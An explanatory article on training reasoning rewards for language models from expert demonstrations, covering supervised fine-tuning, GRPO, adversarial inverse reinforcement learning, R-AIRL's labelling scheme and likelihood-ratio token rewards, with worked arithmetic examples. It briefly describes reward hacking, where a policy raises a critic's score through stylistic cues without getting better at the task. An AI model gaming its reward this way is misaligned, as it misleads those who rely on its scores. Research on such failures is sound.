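# Learning reasoning rewards from expert chains of thought

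## What a learned reasoning reward is and where the idea comes from

A learned reasoning reward is a score that a second trained model, rather than an answer key, gives to a language model's written reasoning or final answer. Researchers collect solutions to a set of problems from a person or a stronger model, and have the language model attempt the same problems. They then train the second model to tell the two sets of solutions apart, or to tell good solutions from bad ones. The language model keeps attempting problems, with the second model's score as its reward.

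The method appeals most where nobody can write a program to check answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as examples. They note that many such fields have abundant expert answers, such as highly upvoted Stack Exchange posts.

A few terms recur. The policy is the language model in training. Its trace, or chain of thought, is the reasoning it writes before the final answer, and an expert demonstration is a solution from a human expert or a stronger model. The critic is the model that gives the score; a critic whose training task is to tell expert text from policy text is a discriminator. A verifier is a program or answer key that settles whether an answer is correct. (Usage varies here: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts learned reward models as verifiers alongside answer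 checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers.)

### One question, three solutions

A baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and sells twenty rolls. How many are left? The expert demonstration is "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 20 = 28. The answer is 28." The policy makes two attempts.

- Attempt A: "A tray holds a dozen, so two trays make 24 and four make 48. Take away the 20 sold and that leaves 28."
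- Attempt B: "4 × 12 = 46. 46 − 20 = 28. The answer is 28."

Attempt B contains two slips that happen to cancel. Four twelves are 48, and 46 − 20 is 26.

A reward that tracks correct answers rates the attempts equally. One that tracks sound reasoning ranks A above B. One that tracks resemblance to the demonstration ranks B far above A, since B differs from the expert's text in two characters. The main thing to find out about a critic is which of these rankings it produces. Its training score isn't enough to determine this, because a critic can become very good at distinguishing the expert's text from the policy's by tracking any of these three properties.

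### Copying the demonstration

The plainest use of the demonstration involves no reward at all. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to predict the expert's text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With x for the problem and y for the expert's solution, *RASFT* (2026) gives the loss, averaged over the dataset, as

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the policy assigns. Every token of the demonstration counts equally, and the text to the right of the bar is always the expert's own. Researchers in robotics and control call the same procedure behavioural cloning.

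That conditioning causes a problem because the policy continues an expert's text in training but its own text in use. Once it has produced "4 × 12 = 46", it has reached a state that no demonstration contains, and SFT has taught it nothing in particular about what to do next. Cai and colleagues call this a training-inference distribution mismatch. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the same fault in control problems, where small errors carry the learner into unfamiliar states and compound there, so cloning tends to succeed only with a lot of data. As a rough illustration, a policy with a 1% chance of leaving familiar states at each token would get through a 200-token solution without doing so about 13% of the time. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,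 add that SFT gives the policy no objective for comparing alternative steps or for recovering from a mistake.

How much this matters depends on the task. In Ho and Ermon's experiments on simulated physical control, cloning never got past 60% of expert performance at making a humanoid walk, but it needed less expert data than their own method on a simple reaching task.

### Practising against a verifier

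Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because it is on-policy: the policy trains on text that it has just sampled. The usual algorithm for reasoning is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of solutions to a single problem and a verifier gives each one a reward R of 1 or 0. Then, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets it out, each solution's advantage is

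A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts at the baker's problem end in 28, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any probability, and a penalty keeps the policy near a reference model. Earlier methods trained an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, but GRPO drops it and compares each attempt with the others in its group.

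Because of this design, a learned critic can replace the verifier with almost no change to the algorithm, with its score used as R. But when all eight attempts fail, a verifier gives eight zeros and the policy learns nothing from the problem, while a critic with graded scores still rates some failures above others, and GRPO reinforces the top ones. This helps if the scores reflect how close each attempt came to a correct solution, but does harm if they reflect how the attempt is laid out.

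A verifier also has a weakness, since attempts A and B both earn 1. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) addresses this problem. In one of its experiments, a verifier model is given the question and the trace and has to predict the answer. This test is informative because a careful reader who saw only the working in attempt B, without the final figure, would arrive at 26.

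### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and searches for a reward under which that behaviour is near-optimal, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) distinguish cloning, which reproduces "how" an expert acts, from IRL, which tries to recover "why", meaning what the expert was aiming at. Once recovered, that aim can be optimised again when circumstances change.

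Behaviour does not uniquely determine a reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) builds on an older result about reward shaping, in which a designer adds intermediate bonuses that cancel by the end. For example, if the designer adds one point for each line of working and subtracts all those points at the last token, every complete solution keeps its original total. The best policy is therefore the same, but the line-by-line scores are very different. Expert solutions are equally consistent with both rewards, which makes it hard to learn from them which *step* deserves credit.

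Early IRL was also slow, because many algorithms solved a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon proved that finding a reward by IRL and then optimising it amounts to finding a policy whose states and actions are distributed like the expert's, and they trained a policy to match that distribution directly. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), adapts a technique from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had trained a generator against a discriminator that estimates whether a sample is real or generated. In GAIL the policy takes the generator's role. Each round samples behaviour from the policy, updates the discriminator to distinguish it from the expert's, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the policy's behaviour harder to distinguish. On the humanoid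 task where cloning stalled, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried, but it needed about as many practice runs as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

GAIL produces a policy and no lasting reward. Fu and colleagues wanted the reward as well, and their adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) gets it by fixing the discriminator's form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

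Here f is a learned function and π is the policy's known probability for the action. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, so f serves as the expert's reward.

The AIRL transfer experiments are the best early evidence on what such a reward contains. In the first, a simulated point learned to reach a goal in a maze, and then the wall was moved. Rewards that depended on both state and action led the new policy along the old, now blocked path because they had encoded the expert's moves. AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal. In the second, two legs of a simulated ant were shrunk and disabled. AIRL's state-only reward brought the ant to a score of 130, compared with 316 for training on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's policy carried over unchanged. When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, so a test on the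 training task would not have shown which reward had captured the goal.

AIRL's formula can be applied to language models, but its guarantee does not carry over. Fu and colleagues' proof that a state-only reward is the true one, up to a constant, requires the states to be linked through shared predecessors. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each such prefix has exactly one predecessor, itself minus the last token, so the required links are missing. The prefix also contains every past action, so the term "state-only" means little here.

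### What the ideal discriminator computes

Take one possible solution to a problem. Let p_E be the probability that the expert writes it and π the probability that the policy does, and suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of samples from each. For this solution, training pushes D towards the value that maximises

p_E log D + π log(1 − D).

Setting the derivative p_E/D − π/(1 − D) to zero gives

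D = p_E / (p_E + π).

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this identity for generative adversarial networks in general. The logit of D, which is the quantity AIRL uses as its reward, follows in one line:

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p_E / π).

If the expert writes a solution with probability 0.2 and the policy with probability 0.05, then D is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 and the logit is log 4, about 1.39. The reward is positive because the policy writes this solution less often than the expert does. It shrinks to zero as the policy's probability rises to 0.2, and turns negative above that.

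| Expert probability | Policy probability | D | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.005 | −5.30 |

The derivation guarantees that the ideal discriminator measures how much more often the expert than the policy would write a given text. It doesn't involve correctness or soundness. The table's last row could therefore describe both of the policy's attempts. Attempt A is sound but written in an unfamiliar style, so an expert who always sets out sums in the same way will almost never write it. Attempt B is in a familiar style but unsound, so an expert who can multiply will almost never write it either. If both attempts have the pair of probabilities in that row, both score −5.30.

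A real discriminator may well do worse than score them equally. It is a neural network trained on a limited sample, and it can learn to tell two authors apart by layout or phrasing long before it learns to do so by their arithmetic. Fanconi and colleagues warn that a naive split, with all expert text on one side and all policy text on the other, encourages the critic to discriminate by style instead of by the quality of reasoning.

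The case for optimism rests on another result from Goodfellow and colleagues, who showed that the adversarial game reaches its optimum only when the two distributions are identical. A policy that writes exactly what the expert writes, with the same frequency, is as correct and as sound as the expert. In practice, however, training stops well short of that optimum, and the theorem does not determine which similarities to the expert the policy learns first. A policy could pick up the expert's style early and the expert's arithmetic late, or never.

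At the optimum, the critic also cannot rank solutions. D is 0.5 and the logit is 0 for every solution, which is why Fu and colleagues consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Cai and colleagues saw a version of this in practice. Their critic, which judged one answer at a time, drifted towards random guessing as the policy improved, and training became unstable. AIRL's f can still rank solutions at the optimum, where it equals log p_E, or −1.61 for the solution with expert probability 0.2. But log p_E is the log-probability of the text under the expert, so f still measures resemblance to the expert.

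### What text the critic receives

How much resemblance to the expert differs from correctness depends a good deal on the discriminator's input. Suppose it receives only the final answer to the baker's question. The expert always answers 28, and the policy gives that answer a quarter of the time. For the answer 28, D is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and for every other answer it is 0. In the group of eight attempts, rewards of 0.8 and 0 standardise to the same +1.73 and −0.58 that the verifier produced, so this discriminator would train the policy just as a verifier does. It needs a reliable expert and a question with one right answer in one agreed form. Like the verifier, it gives attempts A and B the same score.

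Cai and colleagues give their critic only the answers, not the reasoning traces, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also works from reference answers without expert traces. A critic that is given only answers cannot reward the policy for imitating how an expert thinks, or penalise bad reasoning that leads to a good answer.

Other critics score the whole response. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a discriminator that gives one score to the complete text. They say this captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics", which is much of the purpose when copying a chat model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also trains a discriminator on complete outputs, but only on those that have already passed a verifier. Because the verifier checks correctness, the discriminator only has to judge how closely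 a correct solution resembles a human one.

Fanconi and colleagues instead score individual tokens, hoping to locate where a solution goes wrong. In attempt B, the token "46" would get a low score. Neither an answer-only critic nor a single score for the whole text can locate the error this way. The ambiguity of shaped rewards is also most severe at the token level, because many different token-by-token scores fit the same demonstrations.

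For some tasks, the choice of the critic's input hardly helps. In poetry, one of Cai and colleagues' three test tasks, the answer is the poem itself, so even a critic that receives only answers is judging wording throughout.

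## Choosing which traces count as good and which as bad

Whatever text the critic receives, it learns from a set of good examples and a set of bad ones that the researchers choose. Training rewards it for using any difference between the two sets, including differences the researchers didn't intend.

### Sorting by author

The simplest rule labels every expert demonstration good and every policy attempt bad. This naive split needs no answer key and works for any kind of text, and several recent systems use it. Ye and colleagues, who copy a chat model, train their discriminator to score the chat model's reply above the policy's. Lee, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models*, do the same for models that answer questions about images. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also learns its reward by classifying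 demonstrations against policy text, but the reward consists of coefficients on properties of the response, so a person can see which properties it depends on.

The problem is that "good" now means "written by the expert". Suppose the expert solves every problem and the policy solves three-quarters of them. A critic that judged correctness perfectly but could not tell who wrote a solution would label every correct solution good. It would be right about all of the expert's solutions but only a quarter of the policy's, for an accuracy of 62.5% with equal numbers of each. A critic that could not do arithmetic but could detect a formatting habit found in all of the expert's solutions and none of the policy's would score 100%.

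The human solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems often used in this research, contain calculator annotations in double angle brackets, which a language model rarely writes unprompted. Unless researchers remove these annotations, the critic can use them from the start to tell human solutions from model ones without judging the reasoning.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, call this problem heterogeneity and warn that it can lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without getting better at the task. To reduce it, they fine-tune a copy of the policy on the demonstrations, then use the copy's samples as the good traces and the original policy's samples as the bad ones. Since both sets come from nearly the same model, they have fewer accidental differences.

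Everything the fine-tuned copy writes counts as good, including its mistakes. Fine-tuning also passes on the expert's phrasing, so the good and bad traces still differ partly in style. The method grew out of work on aligning models with human preferences, and Cai and colleagues point out that it was not tried on tasks that need much reasoning.

### Sorting by answer

Fanconi and colleagues sort mainly by the final answer. They call their method Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning, or R-AIRL, and an earlier version of the paper carries the title *Learning Reasoning Reward Models from Expert Demonstration via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Write y for a trace, yᴱ for the expert's trace on the same problem, O(y) for the final answer of a trace and C(yᴱ) for a deliberately damaged copy of the expert's trace. The piles are then:

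- Good: every expert trace, plus each policy trace with O(y) = O(yᴱ).
- Bad: each policy trace with O(y) ≠ O(yᴱ), plus, optionally, the damaged copies C(yᴱ).

Matching the policy's final answer to the expert's is answer agreement. R-AIRL rebuilds both piles at every training step from the policy's latest attempts.

Labeling policy attempts by whether they reach the expert's answer makes authorship a less reliable guide to the label, especially when the policy is good. Suppose a problem has one expert trace, one damaged copy of it and eight policy attempts, two of which reach the expert's answer. A critic that calls everything in the expert's style good and everything in the policy's style bad gets seven of the ten labels right. It gets only three right if six attempts reach the answer, and nine if none does. So on problems that the policy cannot yet solve, R-AIRL's labels are almost the same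 as if every expert trace were good and every policy trace bad, and the damaged copy is the only trace that a critic judging by style gets wrong.

The damaged copies matter for that reason. They keep the expert's vocabulary and layout but contain an error, so the critic has to read the content to place them. For arithmetic, Fanconi and colleagues alter the numbers in the solution. The earliest version of their method used three edits:

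- flip the sign of an arithmetic operator;
- shift a number by a small random amount;
- swap the final answer with a number from earlier in the working.

It applied them to policy traces as well as expert ones. Trained without these edits, that version solved noticeably fewer problems.

Medical reasoning contains few numbers to alter, so a strong model writes plausible but wrong reasoning instead. If the expert reasons from bleeding gums and a poor diet to a vitamin C deficiency, the model might reason from the same bleeding gums to a vitamin K deficiency. Such errors are closer to those a policy would make. But if the model's phrasing differs from the expert's, the critic can learn to penalize that phrasing instead of the medical errors.

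### One problem through the construction

Fanconi and colleagues display their token scores on a GSM8K question about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the question is how much she makes per day. The table sorts one expert trace, four possible policy attempts and three damaged copies into the piles. The texts are simplified for illustration.

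| Trace | Naive split | R-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. 9 × 2 = 18. Answer 18 | good | good |
| Policy 1: 3 + 4 = 7. 16 − 7 = 9. 9 × 2 = 18. Answer 18 | bad | good |
| Policy 2: 16 − 3 = 13. 13 × 2 = 26. Answer 26 | bad | bad |
| Policy 3: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. 9 × 2 = 16. Answer 16 | bad | bad |
| Policy 4: 3 + 4 = 8. 16 − 8 = 9. 9 × 2 = 18. Answer 18 | bad | good |
| Operator flipped: 16 + 3 − 4 = 9. 9 × 2 = 18. Answer 18 | not used | bad |
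| Number shifted: 16 − 3 − 4 = 11. 9 × 2 = 18. Answer 18 | not used | bad |
| Answer swapped: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. 9 × 2 = 18. Answer 9 | not used | bad |

R-AIRL corrects the naive split's label for policy 1, a sound solution that does the sum in a different order. But it mislabels policy 4, where two mistakes cancel out, as in attempt B in the bakery example.

Two of the damaged copies are labeled bad even though they end in the correct answer, 18. They are the only traces in R-AIRL's construction whose label depends on the working and not on the answer. They also conflict with policy 4, because the critic learns that a false sum followed by the right answer is bad in the expert's text but good in the policy's.

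Artificial errors like the flipped operator also leave a false line, which a critic can catch by checking that line alone. Policy 2 contains no false line, but it leaves out the muffins, and the critic can detect that only by going back to the question. A critic that learns mainly from altered numbers might therefore be good at catching calculation errors and poor at catching misreadings.

### From trace labels to token scores

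R-AIRL's critic is a language model used as a token classifier. After each token it outputs D, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the text so far belongs to the good set. In the earliest version, the critic came from the same model family as the policy and was usually smaller, for instance a one-billion-parameter Llama model for an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy. Its input is the question and the trace up to the current token, without the expert's answer.

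Its loss is a masked binary cross-entropy:

L = −E_good [ Σₜ mₜ log D(yₜ) ] − E_bad [ Σₜ mₜ log(1 − D(yₜ)) ]

E_good and E_bad are averages over the good and bad traces, so the two groups count equally whatever their sizes. The mask mₜ is 1 at tokens where the critic makes a prediction and 0 elsewhere. Every token takes the label of its whole trace, so even the correct first line of policy 3 trains the critic towards 0.

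A tally on the table's eight traces shows what comes of that. The good pile holds three traces and the bad pile five. The line "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" opens one of the three good traces and two of the five bad ones, so the value of D that minimises the loss after that line is

D = (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/5) ≈ 0.45.

If "9 × 2 = 18" comes next, one good trace and one bad trace remain, and D rises to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63. If "9 × 2 = 16" comes next, only a bad trace remains and D falls to 0.

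The reward is the logit of D, as in AIRL. That gives −0.18 after the first line, +0.51 after the correct second line and minus infinity after the wrong one. To keep such values from disrupting training, R-AIRL clips the rewards to between −β and β. It then standardises them against the average rewards of the other attempts in the GRPO group.

So a correct line can receive a slightly negative reward because the traces that begin with it often go wrong later. D estimates how texts that start this way tend to end up. Fanconi and colleagues notice something similar in their trained critics, where tokens after an error score badly even when they are sound in themselves. They compare this to a value function, the reinforcement-learning term for an estimate of future reward. A trained critic learns from thousands of problems together instead of keeping a separate tally for each, so it may learn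 that "9 × 2 = 16" is wrong anywhere. Fanconi and colleagues test whether it does by checking where the scores fall in faulty traces.

The mask gives three variants:

- Sparse: the critic scores only the last token.
- Interval: it scores every k-th token.
- Dense: it scores every token.

The earlier version also had a step-wise variant that scored at the ends of sentences and lines.

In the sparse and interval variants, most tokens have no score of their own, so R-AIRL gives each of them the score of the next scored token. Suppose a trace has twelve tokens, the critic scores every fourth, and the scores are +1.1, +0.4 and −2.0. Tokens 1 to 4 then get +1.1, tokens 5 to 8 get +0.4 and tokens 9 to 12 get −2.0. If the mistake is at token 11, tokens 9 and 10 also get −2.0 even though they come before it. The sparse variant would give all twelve tokens −2.0, so training would discourage a correct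 opening line as strongly as the error. GRPO with a verifier also gives every token in a trace the same credit.

### Answer agreement as a verifier in disguise

R-AIRL uses answer agreement to label traces and reject the wrong ones, although Fanconi and colleagues present it as a method for settings without a verifier. They write that earlier process-reward methods rely on a correctness signal to do this, whereas "we do not assume a programmatic verifier". Their pseudocode constructs the training sets "based on answer correctness", and they choose which saved version of the model to keep by its accuracy on validation questions.

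Without the damaged copies, every trace in the good pile ends in the expert's answer and no trace in the bad pile does. At the last token, where the critic's input is the whole text, the critic that minimises the loss therefore outputs 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other. Neither the expert's reasoning nor the policy's affects this output. After clipping, the sparse variant gives rewards of β and −β, which standardise to the same advantages as an answer key's 1 and 0.

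In GSM8K, the answer key is the last line of each human solution, so comparing a policy trace with the expert's answer is the same as checking it with a verifier.

The trained critic still differs from an answer key in some ways. It never sees the expert's answer when it scores, so it can judge a solution to a question that nobody has answered. Fanconi and colleagues use this at inference by letting the critic choose among several sampled solutions. Interval and dense scores can also distinguish one part of a trace from another, and the damaged copies provide labels that an answer key could not. But every question on which R-AIRL trains the policy must still come with an expert answer that a program can compare.

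If the expert's answer is wrong, an independent answer key would catch the error, but labeling traces by agreement with the expert's answer marks policy traces with the correct answer as bad and those that repeat the error as good.

Both methods have a weakness on multiple-choice questions, where a guess can match the expert's answer. On MedReason, the medical dataset that Fanconi and colleagues use, random choice scores about 20%. A policy that knows the answer to half of such questions and guesses on the rest would match the expert 60% of the time, and one in six of those matches would be luck. Early in training the share could be much higher, since one of their policies started out no better than chance on MedReason. For such a policy, the traces counted as good may include many whose reasoning did nothing to produce the answer.

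In open-ended fields, where a verifier is hardest to write, two good answers are seldom the same string. Exact matching would find almost no agreement, so nearly every policy trace would be labeled bad, and R-AIRL would roughly revert to the naive split plus damaged copies. Researchers could ask another model whether two answers are equivalent, but that model would then be acting as a verifier and would make its own errors. Fanconi and colleagues tested only on questions with short, matchable answers and left open-ended text to future work.

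So avoiding a verifier conflicts with getting labels that bear on correctness. Cai and colleagues do without a verifier, but they label traces by who wrote them. R-AIRL's labels bear on correctness, but they use information that would have been enough to build a verifier. Fanconi and colleagues treat GRPO with a ground-truth checker as an upper bound for their method, which fits the view of R-AIRL's critic as an imperfect, learned copy of that checker.

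### Where the demonstrations come from

The expert traces in R-AIRL's three datasets come from different sources. People wrote the GSM8K solutions. A language model wrote the MedReason traces, and doctors checked them. A model also wrote the traces for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark that covers many subjects. "Expert reasoning" in MedReason and MMLU-Pro therefore means the output of a stronger model, and a critic that learns to prefer it may learn that model's habits along with its knowledge. The doctors' check gives some protection against medical errors in MedReason, but not against habits of style.

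Fanconi and colleagues pair each question with one expert trace and use about 7,000 training questions from MedReason. They did not vary the number of questions, so their results do not show how few would be enough. Ye and colleagues used 200,000 prompts, with one reply from the chat model to each, but their task was open conversation and they labeled replies only by who wrote them.

Answer agreement probably makes more use of each demonstration. An expert trace serves as a good example and a source of damaged copies, and its final answer also labels every attempt the policy makes at that question. With eight attempts per question, one pass over 7,000 questions yields 56,000 labelled policy traces. Labelling attempts requires only the final answer, so someone with 1,000 full solutions and 10,000 bare answers could label attempts at all 11,000 questions, though the traces labelled good would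 then contain far more policy text than expert text. A bare answer is much less useful under the naive split, unless the critic reads only answers, as Cai and colleagues' does.

If each question has only one expert demonstration, the critic can memorise that trace and recognise it without evaluating the reasoning, because the expert's text stays the same each time the question recurs while the policy's attempts change. Ye and colleagues repeat the trace even more often, since they compare the one teacher reply with all eight of the policy's replies in a group. Lee and colleagues instead collect several responses to each question from the teacher models and an equal number from the policy, so their critic is trained on some of the variation in the teachers' responses.

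Several demonstrations per problem would also make answer agreement more reliable when the expert makes mistakes. If each expert trace has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, at least two out of three are right 97% of the time, so the majority answer is a better standard than a single answer. But traces sampled from one model tend to repeat its mistakes, which would make the gain smaller.

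## Computing token-level rewards from likelihood ratios

R-AIRL trains a classifier to score each token. Researchers can get token scores with less compute, because a language model already assigns a probability to every token. They fine-tune one copy of the policy on the demonstrations, leave a second copy unchanged, and compare the probabilities the two copies assign to each token of the policy's text.

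### Two copies of one model

Call the fine-tuned copy π_E, since it stands in for the expert, and the untouched copy π_ref. When the policy writes the token yₜ, its reward is

rₜ = log π_E(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The reward is positive for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, negative for tokens it made less likely, and zero for tokens whose likelihood did not change. The original and fine-tuned models both stay fixed while the policy trains, so there is no critic to update.

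A model's probability for a whole trace is the product of its token probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the token rewards add up to the log ratio of the whole trace:

Σₜ rₜ = log π_E(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

This is close to log(p_E/π), the logit of the ideal discriminator. But π_E is only a model of the expert, fitted to a limited set of demonstrations, and π_ref stays fixed while the policy moves away from it.

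In the baker's rolls example, suppose the expert tends to open a solution with "First,". The probabilities below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| What the policy writes | π_E | π_ref | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First," to open the solution | 0.80 | 0.20 | +1.39 |
| "48" after "4 × 12 =" | 0.80 | 0.20 | +1.39 |
| "−" after "48. 48" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "46" after "4 × 12 =" | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
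| "A" to open the solution, as in attempt A | 0.001 | 0.05 | −3.91 |

The stock opening and the decisive multiplication get the same reward because the formula depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is equal for both. The minus sign is essential to the solution but gets no reward because both copies gave it a high probability. The penalty for attempt A's harmless opening is more than five times the penalty for attempt B's arithmetic error.

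The stronger the reference model, the larger the share of the reward that probably goes to style. If π_ref is already good at arithmetic and writes "48" with probability 0.98, fine-tuning can hardly raise that probability, so the multiplication gets almost no reward while "First," still gets 1.39.

### What the policy learns from this reward

The penalty that keeps the policy near the reference copy is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π − log π_ref over the policy's own text. With a penalty of weight β, and r(y) for the total reward of trace y, the policy maximises

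Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible traces. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives log(π/π_ref) = r/β plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting r = log(π_E/π_ref) turns the exponential into (π_E/π_ref)^(1/β), so

π* ∝ π_E^(1/β) · π_ref^(1−1/β).

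At β = 1 the reference copy no longer affects the optimum, which is π_E itself. Even if the sampling and updating worked perfectly, they would only recover the model that supervised fine-tuning had already produced. Conversely, *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a fixed reward that the dataset determines.

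When β is below 1, the policy moves past π_E in the direction from the reference copy to the fine-tuned one. For example, suppose a problem has two possible solutions, with π_E = (0.6, 0.4) and π_ref = (0.2, 0.8). At β = 0.5 the formula becomes π_E²/π_ref, which gives 0.36/0.2 = 1.8 for the first solution and 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 for the second. These normalise to (0.9, 0.1).

| β | First solution | Second solution |
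|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

If the first solution is correct and the second wrong, extrapolating improves the policy beyond π_E. But the formula also extrapolates habits. Suppose the expert and π_E both open 30% of solutions with "First,", while π_ref opens 5% that way. At β = 0.5, the trained policy opens 78% of its solutions that way. It resembles the expert less than π_E does, because it exaggerates the differences between the expert and the reference model.

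### Where the reward came from

The reward comes from robotics and control. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) cloned a policy from demonstrations and derived the reward that would make it optimal. That reward is α(log q − log p), where q is the cloned policy, p is a uniform prior over actions, and α is the weight of the KL penalty. They proved that it differs from the expert's true reward only by shaping terms that cancel along a trajectory, provided that the expert was also optimising a reward under such a penalty. They then trained the policy further with a smaller penalty weight, β < α, because the cloned policy is already optimal when the weights are equal. This is the same condition as β < 1 above.

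The method can help a good deal in control. In one test, they computed policies for a small grid world with one goal and one forbidden state in calm conditions, then added random wind. The cloned policy scored 0.002 because the wind blew the agent into states the demonstrations didn't cover. The policy refined with the ratio reward scored 0.044, close to the expert's 0.052.

Two things behind that result are missing in text. The first is a way back. The refined policy could steer towards familiar states, but a language model that has written "46" cannot unwrite it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason why training on a model's own samples added little accuracy in their experiments. (A model can of course write "wait, that should be 48", but it learns this from demonstrations only if the expert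 makes mistakes and corrects them in writing.)

The other is a sensible reward in unfamiliar states. Watson and colleagues want the reward to be zero there, so the cloned policy has to revert to the prior wherever it has no data. Ordinary neural networks don't do this, so Watson and colleagues designed an output layer that approximately does. A fine-tuned language model has no such layer. After "4 × 12 = 46", a line that no demonstration contains, π_E and π_ref still assign probabilities to the next token, but the difference between them depends on how fine-tuning happened to change the model's predictions on text it never trained on. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) extends the method to large pretrained robot models, again with a uniform prior.

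### An early test on language models

Wulfmeier and colleagues brought inverse reinforcement learning to language models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Their main method adds one term to the supervised fine-tuning loss. For each expert token the loss is

−log π + λ(v + log π − γv′)²,

where v and v′ are the model's estimates of future reward before and after the token, and γ is a discount close to 1. With λ = 0 this is plain supervised fine-tuning. The bracket is itself a reward, made of a log-probability plus a difference in values, so it has the same form as Watson and colleagues' reward before they drop the shaping terms. The offline version needs no sampling from the policy.

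To compare the learned reward with measures of quality, they then sampled text from the model, added up the reward over each sample, and computed the rank correlation between these totals and the usual score for the task.

| Task and score | Learned reward | Same reading at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

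ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference, so the learned reward predicted overlap with a reference text far better than it predicted a right answer. Wulfmeier and colleagues think the figure for GSM8K is low because the score depends only on the final number and not on the rest of the trace. That may well be part of the reason, but a low figure would also be expected if the reward had learned to recognise the wording of the demonstrations. The comparison across three tasks cannot separate the two explanations.

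### Ratios trained on right and wrong answers

The numerator of the ratio doesn't have to be a model that imitates. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the score of a solution as

r(y) = c · log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)),

with a scale factor c, which they set to 0.05. They train π_φ as a classifier, so that a sigmoid of r(y) predicts whether the solution's answer is correct. The labels come from an answer key, and each applies to a whole solution. But since the score is a log ratio, it splits into token rewards in the way shown above, and nobody has to label a single step.

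Their main theorem explains what the token rewards mean. Take a prefix h, and let z be the different ways in which π_ref might continue it. The average of π_φ(y)/π_ref(y) over those continuations is

Σ π_ref(z | h) · π_φ(h) π_φ(z | h) / (π_ref(h) π_ref(z | h)) = π_φ(h) / π_ref(h),

because π_ref(z | h) cancels and the probabilities π_φ(z | h) sum to one. So the rewards earned up to any point equal c times the log of the average of exp(r/c) over possible endings. The next token's reward is the change in that quantity.

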